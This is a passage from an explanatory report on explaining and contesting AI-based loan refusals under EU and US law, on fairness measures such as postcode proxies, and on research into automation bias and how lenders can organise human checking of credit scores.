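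Some national courts had asked for less. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted the overall weights of the factors, without any explanation of the individual case. Their position is hard to reconcile with a duty to explain what the firm did with this customer's data.

The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. Automated processing only has to form part of the assessment, so the argument about "solely" does not arise. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski points out that "logic" is still vague. It could mean anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full mathematical description.

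Article 86 of the AI Act probably adds little for loans. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that the Directive displaces it for credit scoring. It matters more for uses such as recruitment. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, does not seem to postpone Article 86, since it postpones sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how useful the right will be until those rules apply.

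In the US, a lender's duty to explain a credit refusal comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender normally has 30 days to notify a refused applicant, and must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

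The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender pick the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The SHAP values in the worked example showed that changing the comparison can change the main reason from time in job to income. Two notices that give different reasons for the same refusal could therefore both comply.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, issued circulars on AI credit denials in 2022 and 2023. It warned that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons, and that ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form may not be enough. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies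 even if a circular has been withdrawn.

### What it takes to overturn a refusal

An applicant who thinks a lender's refusal was a mistake needs reasons that help to prove it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a refusal from *recourse*, in which the applicant accepts the refusal and asks what to change before applying again. The paper judges a decision by the lender's own standards, partly because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court.

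Their argument depends on the differences between the following decisions:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve people who would in fact repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve an applicant if p(x) > τ. Here x is the applicant's true details, p(x) is the real probability of repayment for people with those details, and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The *actual* decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the details on file.

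The actual decision can go wrong because the model's estimate is off or because the file is. Even an epistemically correct decision can turn out to be normatively wrong, since some people with poor prospects do repay. Freiesleben and colleagues use these differences to define four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
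| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true details justify approval at the lender's own threshold | Wrong data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar details | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
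| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar details | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels are grounds for reversing the refusal. The usual explanation methods reach only the bottom two, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues give an example based on German credit data. A model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. In LIME's explanation, too, asking for more improved the applicant's chances. An applicant might reasonably take this as proof of a mistake, but it doesn't show which decision is mistaken, and perhaps the model should have refused both. The model also performed poorly. It was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone, since 70% of the applicants in the data were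 good risks.

They also construct a case in which the decision about the person receiving the explanation is correct. Suppose the true chance of repayment is 20% for one applicant and 26% for a very similar one, and the lender approves anyone above 50%. A faulty model doubles both figures to 40% and 52%, so it refuses the first applicant and approves the second. The first applicant's counterfactual shows that a tiny change would have led to approval. The model's error is approving the similar applicant, whose true chance of repayment is also below 50%.

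LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In the same constructed model, the estimate falls as the true chance of repayment rises above 50%. An applicant with a true chance of 60% gets an estimate of 80%. LIME correctly shows that the estimate moves in the wrong direction, but both figures are above the threshold, so the approval was right, as is every decision about people within ten points of this applicant.

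Anchors finds a short rule, such as "debt ratio above 45 and less than two years in the job", under which the model almost always makes the same decision for similar applicants. A rejected applicant might object that the rule ignores good reasons for approval, such as large savings. If the objection is sound and enough of the people covered by the rule have such reasons, the model must be wrongly rejecting some of them, though not necessarily this applicant.

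The rules of thumb can also be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan. Very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment, so more income doesn't always mean less risk.

### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Applicants have the clearest case for contesting a refusal when the data is wrong. Suppose the credit file includes debts that belong to someone with the same name, and the refused applicant's true debt ratio is 10 per cent, not 50. Then z is −2 + 2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, which is above 0, so the model would have approved the loan. The lender could not dispute this without questioning the model it used to refuse the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see the data on file and to be able to run the model on corrected values.

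Conflicting models are harder to interpret. Suppose the vendor trains 20 models by the same process, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and they are equally accurate overall. For one applicant, 13 would refuse and 7 would approve. If approval is the correct decision, 13 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 7 are. In general,

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

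so the vendor's process gets this applicant wrong at least 35% of the time, if the 20 models are typical. The formula assumes that the applicant's data are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the vendor should choose the models at random and without looking at the applicant's details, which would stop it from picking models that agree.

This is good evidence that the decision is close to arbitrary, but the 35% describes the training process, not this refusal. Most of the models refused the applicant, and that may be the right decision. The disagreement between models therefore seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to approve the loan automatically. Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because all 20 models could share a fault from the training data.

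The applicant may also know something the model has no input for. The refused applicant has been in the current job for one year, which counts heavily against them. Perhaps they have worked at the same hospital for ten years and got a new contract last year when another company took over the hospital. The figure on file is correct, but a sensible loan officer would want to know about the ten years.

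Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with extra information makes no more wrong decisions, on average, than an ideal model without it. But loan officers are not ideal models, and some will be swayed by a good story that has nothing to do with repayment. Nobody has a model of how each new fact should change the probability of repayment, so the applicant has to argue that the fact matters and often ends up negotiating with the loan officer. The case for listening to the applicant is strongest when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for that applicant is uncertain.

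Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all this evidence. The GDPR lets them express their point of view on an automated decision, and an explanation could include test queries or a report on conflicting models. This reading goes well beyond what the court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It would also be expensive, since each competing model must be good enough to use. The right to see and correct personal data is much less controversial, and it supports the strongest of these challenges.

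### Letting applicants test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, counting information as useful for contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. By this standard, the odd result about the loan of 1,382 could be useful. It would be a good reason to review the file, though it wouldn't entitle the applicant to the loan.

Huang and Grote are mainly concerned about who chooses the counterfactual. Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, so a lender could disclose only those that don't embarrass it. They discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit after employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs, partly because of personality tests. Behm needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. Being told "If you had had a PhD, you would have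 got the job" wouldn't have helped him, though it might also have been true.

A search for the smallest change will often miss the useful counterfactual. Even checking every forbidden reason can be a lot of work, because traits have to be tested together as well as one at a time. A model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, although changing only their race or only their sex would have made no difference. Five such traits with two values each give 31 combinations to test.

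Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. People know things about themselves that the lender doesn't, and this way the lender can't choose the questions. The number is limited because the answers can reveal other people's data or let someone copy the model. Someone can copy a simple model from only a few exact scores, so the lender might return only "approve" or "refuse".

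Applicants may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about their own life but not which part matters. They suggest that case workers with legal and technical knowledge help applicants use their few queries well. This would cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is reasonable. They haven't tested the idea on real applicants.

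They also recognise that queries are a clumsy way to find a clerical error. If an applicant's debt ratio is wrong, a counterfactual reveals the error only if it happens to mention debt and the applicant notices that the figure is impossible. The lender could just show the applicant the record and ask whether it is correct.

### Explanation and justification

Górski has a different objection, which is that technical explanations describe how the model reached its output, whereas the law requires a reason why the decision was acceptable. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired during the trial. A court that relies on an expert witness must also give its own reasons, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same.

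A justification to the refused applicant might begin with the lender's duty to assess whether borrowers can repay. It would then state that debt payments already take half of the applicant's income, cite the lender's policy on such cases, and explain why this application wasn't an exception. The applicant could dispute any of these points, but would find much less to dispute in a SHAP contribution of −0.45 for debt ratio.

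A lender can write a convincing justification for almost any decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) finds that the law requires reasons for four purposes: to make decisions better and fairer, to let people challenge them, to respect the people involved, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Having to give reasons may make a human think more carefully, but explaining a model's decision afterwards doesn't change how the model made it. The paper concludes that explanations for end users largely fail at the first three purposes and do very well at the fourth, so they may persuade people to accept decisions they should question.

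Their argument goes too far when applied to a lender, because people still choose the model, the threshold and the rules for exceptions. Someone who expects to defend these choices in writing may make them more carefully. But the warning about persuasion applies to Górski's justifications at least as much as to SHAP charts. Górski suggests that a language model might draft the justifications, with expert rules to guard against false statements.

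The US rule sensibly requires that the reasons a lender gives be ones it actually used. A lender could apply the same test to a justification by querying the model directly to check whether the stated reason affects the score.

### How lawyers and researchers rated the methods

Legal experts who were shown technical explanations were unimpressed by most of them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) invented a bank that used a model to refuse loans, and asked experts on data protection law to act as its legal adviser and assess its explanations. The study drew on nine completed questionnaires and six interviews.

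Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three local explanations. The three local explanations were a SHAP chart for the customer, a pair of counterfactuals from a tool called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a tool called LORE, one for the refusal and one that would have led to approval. The experts found most of the explanations hard to understand and thought they left out information. The chart of the whole model did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer's case.

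A small majority of the experts thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, and one noted that they let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But the experts did not think the counterfactuals or the local SHAP charts would help anyone verify that the decision was lawful and fair. Several wanted plain text alongside the charts, and some of those interviewed also wanted a justification.

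Each expert assessed a correct refusal and an incorrect one, and their answers hardly differed between the two. They seem to have judged what the explanations contained, so the study doesn't show whether any of the explanations would help a customer expose a mistake. State and colleagues contacted only about thirty specialists and don't claim that their results generalize. The experts also had to guess what an ordinary customer would understand.

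In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to score explanation methods against the law. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and brevity. They then decided which properties each provision requires, gave optional and partial requirements less weight, and averaged the results. The table shows some scores for Article 86, calculated from their ratings.

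| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the AI Act's provisions on instructions and human oversight, with 0.84, and on technical documentation, with 0.76.

Sovrano and colleagues warn, with good reason, that the scores do not prove compliance. Anchors came second for Article 86 despite the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. Its brevity made up for this in the average, but a lender usually can't make up for breaking one legal requirement by doing well on another. Even a rating of 1, which means a method lacks the property altogether, earns 0.2.

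The ratings are also matters of judgement. ChatGPT produced the first set, and the researchers then revised every score after reviewing the literature. The rankings held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this didn't test the ratings themselves. SHAP's high rating for stability assumes a fixed model, and Caraker and colleagues found that retraining the model can change the main reason SHAP gives. Article 86 also requires a description of the system's role in the lender's procedure, which none of the ten methods can provide. The scores could help a developer draw up a shortlist of methods, but a purchaser shouldn't accept a score as evidence that a product is lawful.

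### Why a zero attribution does not establish equal treatment

A loan refusal can be correct by the lender's own standards and still be discriminatory. Freiesleben and colleagues leave this problem aside, because a model trained on biased data can make accurate but unfair predictions.

Suppose a different vendor sells a model that has no input for ethnicity and approves everyone from certain postcodes. In those postcodes, 90% of applicants would repay, compared with 70% elsewhere. Of 1,000 applicants from ethnic group A, 900 live in the approved postcodes, compared with 400 of 1,000 from ethnic group B. Within each kind of postcode, the two groups are equally likely to repay.

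SHAP would give ethnicity a contribution of zero for all 2,000 applicants, and the model would also pass the ICO's counterfactual test. Both results would be correct, but neither would reveal that postcodes stand in for ethnicity. A comparison of outcomes would look like this:

| Comparison | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 90% | 40% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 92% | 46% |
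| Approved, among those who would not repay | 75% | 18% |
| Would repay, among those approved | 90% | 90% |
| Would repay, among those refused | 70% | 70% |

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes the three standards behind these rows. *Independence* requires equal approval rates across groups, as in the first row. *Separation* requires each group's approval rate to be the same among people who would repay, and the same among people who would not, as in the next two. *Sufficiency* requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group, as in the last two. A model generally cannot meet all three at once, so someone has to decide which matters most.

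The postcode model meets sufficiency perfectly. A vendor that reported only the last two rows could truthfully claim that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. The second row is the most informative for a lender that wants to treat creditworthy people equally. In that row, the model refuses 70 people from group A and 420 from group B. The gap can't be due to one group being a worse risk, because everyone in the row would repay.

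That comparison is hard to make, because the lender would first have to lend to a random sample of refused applicants. Approval rates are available immediately, so they are a sensible place to start. The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about ethnicity except for mortgages, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds errors.

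Equal figures for the groups would not rule out discrimination against an individual. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform similarly for different groups and still reject a person who would have been accepted with a different ethnicity. If ethnicity is an input, the lender should test its effect directly as well as comparing the groups.

Attributions can help once the lender has found a gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the whole difference between two groups among the inputs. In the postcode example, postcode would account for all 50 points of the difference in approval rates. In census data about income, age and weekly working hours counted against women under most versions of their method, while marital status counted against men.

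The contributions within each group matter too. If an input raises approvals for men and lowers them for women, reducing its influence should help women. If it raises approvals for both but more for men, reducing its influence may narrow the gap by lowering approvals for both groups. A lender shouldn't rely on the attribution to predict which will happen, but it can ask the vendor to retrain the model without the input and compare the approval rates again.

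### What changed in Regulation B

Until July 2026, the gap in the postcode example could have led to a claim under Regulation B even if nobody meant to discriminate. The regulation recognised an *effects test*, which covered neutral rules that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend such a rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another rule would have met that need about as well and done less harm. Here the lender would have pointed to the higher repayment rate in the approved postcodes. A challenger might have replied that the applicants' own incomes and debts predict repayment just as well.

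The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the regulation, lenders no longer have to justify a gap in outcomes between groups or look for a less harmful alternative. They still must not treat applicants differently because of a protected trait, including by deliberately using postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity, and they must still give refused applicants specific reasons.

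This changes which explanations are useful as evidence. An attribution of zero for ethnicity is now more relevant to the federal question, since it supports the claim that the model did not use ethnicity directly. But it can't show why someone chose postcodes as an input, so the lender also needs a process explanation, such as a record, made at the time, of which inputs the vendor considered and why it kept them. A large gap could still be used to argue that the lender meant to discriminate, if the lender knew about the gap and ignored it.

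Other laws may still make the gap itself unlawful. The bureau changed its regulation but not the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so courts may still have to decide what the Act covers. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin in access to services.

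State laws can differ as well. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. A lender that stopped comparing approval rates after the federal change could miss a similar problem in its own model.

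## Whether explanations help users catch wrong outputs

Comparing approval rates can show that a model treats one group worse, but it won't stop the lender from refusing a particular applicant by mistake. The lender relies on its loan officers to catch those mistakes. An officer who sees a score and an explanation has to decide whether to accept the score, and the explanation is worth having only if it improves that decision.

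### Appropriate reliance and automation bias

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. It measures overreliance as the share of the system's wrong outputs that people accept.

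*Automation bias* is a common cause of overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, follows earlier research in defining it as the tendency to use automated cues instead of looking carefully at the information. An officer who overlooks a forged payslip because the system raised no alarm makes an *omission error*, while one who refuses a good applicant because the score is low makes a *commission error*.

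Average accuracy can hide overreliance. The table uses invented counts for loan officers who review 1,000 scores, of which 900 point to the right decision and 100 to the wrong one.

| Result | Score alone | Score with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 900 | 780 | 860 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 830 | 890 |

With the explanation, the officers catch 30 of the system's errors instead of 50. Their overall accuracy still rises from 83% to 89%, but only because they accept the score more often and the score is usually right. A vendor could cite that rise to advertise the explanation as a success, although the lender would do slightly better, at 90%, if it followed every score and had no officers.

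In a 2023 crossover study, forty clinicians examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without it, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. However, 132 of the 290 mistakes they made with the AI (45.5%) were on scans that the AI got wrong and that the same clinician diagnosed correctly without it. The published proportions imply that, on the scans the AI got wrong, the clinicians' accuracy fell from about 77% without the AI to about 67% with it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the study as evidence that assigning and training an overseer doesn't guarantee real oversight.

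Some of those 132 mistakes may just reflect inconsistency, because clinicians also switched from a wrong answer to the right one about 60 times when the AI was wrong. Clinicians corrected 833 mistakes with the AI's help, so they were much better off with it. But all 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that it had ever misled them. A lender therefore can't find out by asking its officers whether they rely too much on the score.

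The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, but users would have longer to come to trust it.

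### What happened when researchers added explanations

Neither of these experiments gave people reasons for the AI's answers. Many early studies found that such explanations made people more accurate. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. An explanation could have improved the results just by persuading people to defer to the AI.

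Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was either a set of highlighted words or a written argument. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, so each could potentially correct the other's mistakes. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's answer and confidence. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

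Professionals can have the same problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some cases and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half also saw image-based explanations. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

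| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. Explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

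The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have made the explanations easy to distrust. A developer looking for shortcuts in the model could test whether it relies on such information, but a clinician with one X-ray and no access to the model can't do much with the explanation.

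Making the whole model readable can also backfire. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, like z in the worked example, with either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could also see the weights.

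People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions more accurately than people who didn't. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The model priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, much too high, and people who saw the weights were less likely to correct these prices. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole US. Rudin's argument for readable models still applies to an auditor who has a week to inspect one, but a loan officer with a few minutes per file might catch more mistakes without seeing the weights.

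Explanations made no clear difference on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, the difference between the averages in standard deviations) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed these results.

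Performance did depend on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). For example, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the same setup with fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a lender might benefit more from officers who are good at assessing credit than from better charts.

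Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about explanations is weaker than it sounds, because the experiments varied greatly and explanations may have helped in some and hurt in others. They also measured overall performance, which Bansal and colleagues found can stay the same while people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Most of the systems in these experiments were also much simpler than current AI assistants, which can explain themselves in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language will make automation bias worse, but reports no study that tested this directly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial of a voice assistant for doctors. The researchers expected the assistant to improve diagnoses and to make doctors repeat more of its mistakes, so they measured the two effects separately.

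### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking an output against what they gain by getting the answer right. An explanation will reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, but will do little if checking the explanation takes as much effort as the task itself.

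A simple inequality captures most of this reasoning. A person checks an output if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, b is what catching an error is worth to that person, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose 5% of scores are wrong and a loan officer would spend up to 60 minutes to avoid a mistake. A check that reliably finds errors is then worth 3 minutes. Reassessing the application from the beginning takes 20 minutes, so the officer accepts the score. If an explanation cuts the check to 2 minutes, the officer does it.

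If the vendor then improves the model so that only 2% of scores are wrong, the check is worth 1.2 minutes and the officer stops checking. The remaining errors are then more likely to go unnoticed. The lender may still want the check, because a bad loan harms it far more than it harms the officer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route, and when the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. In the first study, the line made no detectable difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on large ones, which were hard to solve alone. The researchers had predicted a reduction on both medium and large mazes.

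The later studies varied the effort of checking an explanation and the reward for a correct answer. Written directions ("left, up, right") are tedious to follow, and people who received them accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. When the explanation was a line through the maze that changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

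This account fits most of the studies that found no benefit. Reading an argument for an answer to a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question. Displaying eight weights gives people more to process without pointing them to the unusual apartment.

Jabbour and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because noticing that a model has relied on bone density doesn't seem like much work. One possible reason is that noticing this lets a clinician distrust the model but doesn't reveal the right diagnosis, so the clinician still has to work it out. In a maze, by contrast, a line through a wall shows directly that the AI's answer doesn't work. If this is right, an explanation has to be easy to use and also let people check the answer itself.

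Loan officers can use explanations to catch only some errors. If the explanation names a debt ratio of 50 per cent as the main reason for a low score, the officer can check the figure against the applicant's bank statements in a couple of minutes. But no document shows whether the applicant will repay. If the model gives too much weight to time in the current job, a SHAP chart will show that weight accurately and look normal. Explanations are therefore more likely to help officers catch wrong inputs than wrong weights. This difficulty did not arise in the maze studies, because the AI's explanations showed all its mistakes.

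### Interfaces that might help

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of other reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well they work. Some individual experiments give evidence of effectiveness, but nearly every remedy they tested has a drawback.

**Showing uncertainty.** Displaying the system's confidence is easy, and Bansal and colleagues found it as useful as a full explanation. They also tried giving reasons only for the AI's answer when it was confident, and for the alternative as well when it wasn't, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy. In the knee study, the clinicians saw a colour-coded confidence level and a warning not to trust low values, but the AI misled them most often when its stated confidence was only 25%. Displaying confidence also doesn't help when the system is confidently wrong, as the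 credit model is when a clerk adds a zero to someone's income.

**Withholding doubtful outputs.** The knee researchers estimated what would have happened if the AI had given no diagnosis for the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading cases would have fallen from 132 to 77, and corrections only from 833 to 806. But the clinicians' total mistakes would have dropped by only 8.6%, and the researchers used the same data to choose which outputs to withhold, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it is. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding poor predictions helps when people are more accurate than the AI, but that showing every prediction is better when the AI is more accurate. To choose between the two, a lender would need to know how accurate its officers are without the score.

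Users may catch more wrong outputs if they make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than similar people had in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier test of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the explanation. It reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers, and they tended to do best with the designs they trusted least. A score also saves a loan officer almost no work if the officer assesses every application before seeing it,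 so the lender might ask for this only on large loans or a random sample.

**Pointing to evidence that people can check.** In the fourth apartment experiment, some people saw a note that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. With the note, people who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as people who couldn't. The lender could similarly flag an income ten times what is usual for the applicant's occupation and show the payslip next to it. Checking the payslip takes the officer only a few seconds, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as unusual, and officers may become less careful with files that have no flag.

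### What the organisation has to supply

Even a good interface helps only if someone has the time and freedom to use it. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person recognises bad outputs while the system seems to be working. In *synergy*, people and the system do better together than either would alone. A lender that keeps its loan officers to catch wrong scores is relying on error detection, and a plan for handling applications when the vendor's server is down won't help them catch those errors.

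Gaube and colleagues also stress that oversight has to be deliberate. The organisation should name the people responsible, train them, and state what they should look for. An officer whose job description mentions only processing applications may reasonably assume that checking the model is someone else's job.

Most obviously, users need *time* to check outputs. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI graded badly, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

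A lender could plan the work in a similar way. If a proper check takes 5 minutes and an officer handles 60 applications a day, checking them all would take 5 hours. The officer could instead check the scores just below the cutoff, those with unusual inputs, and a small random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a confident mistake may look ordinary. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's recommendations affected the quality of their decisions, which supports setting aside time for these checks.

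*Training* gives limited help. The clinicians in the knee study saw examples of the AI's correct and incorrect diagnoses before they began, but its mistakes still misled them. The mammogram experiment suggests that long experience of the task gives more protection, though far from complete. The lender therefore has a reason to let officers keep assessing some applications without a score, so that they keep the skill they need to question the scores.

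A user's *authority* affects how much effort it takes to reject an output, as well as whether they're allowed to. *Beyond Automation*, which discusses doctors' responsibility for AI, argues that a clinician can't meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. The EU AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary authority, though these rules have been postponed to December 2027. Suppose the lender lets officers override a score but makes them write a page of justification each time, while accepting the score takes one click. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that officers will override less often, even when they have good grounds. The lender could instead ask for one sentence whether officers accept or override the score, or review a sample of acceptances as closely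 as it reviews overrides.

Feedback is the hardest of these to provide in lending, because loans can take years to go bad and refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The lender can instead mix in test applications with known mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and tell officers afterwards which ones they missed. Lenders could copy the design of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), in which nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans included at least one false alarm from the AI.

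The lender should include plenty of correct scores among the test applications, or officers could do well by rejecting everything. It should also be careful about judging individual officers on the results. If an officer catches 15 of 20 planted mistakes, or 75%, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Results from the whole team are more reliable, and the lender can use them to compare interfaces. If officers catch no more planted mistakes with the vendor's explanations than without them, the lender has little reason to count those explanations as a safeguard, even if officers like them.

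## What a purchaser can obtain from the seller and test

The lender is in the best position to get information before it signs a contract, because the vendor still wants the sale. Afterwards, the lender can insist only on what the contract or the law provides.

### Defining the use

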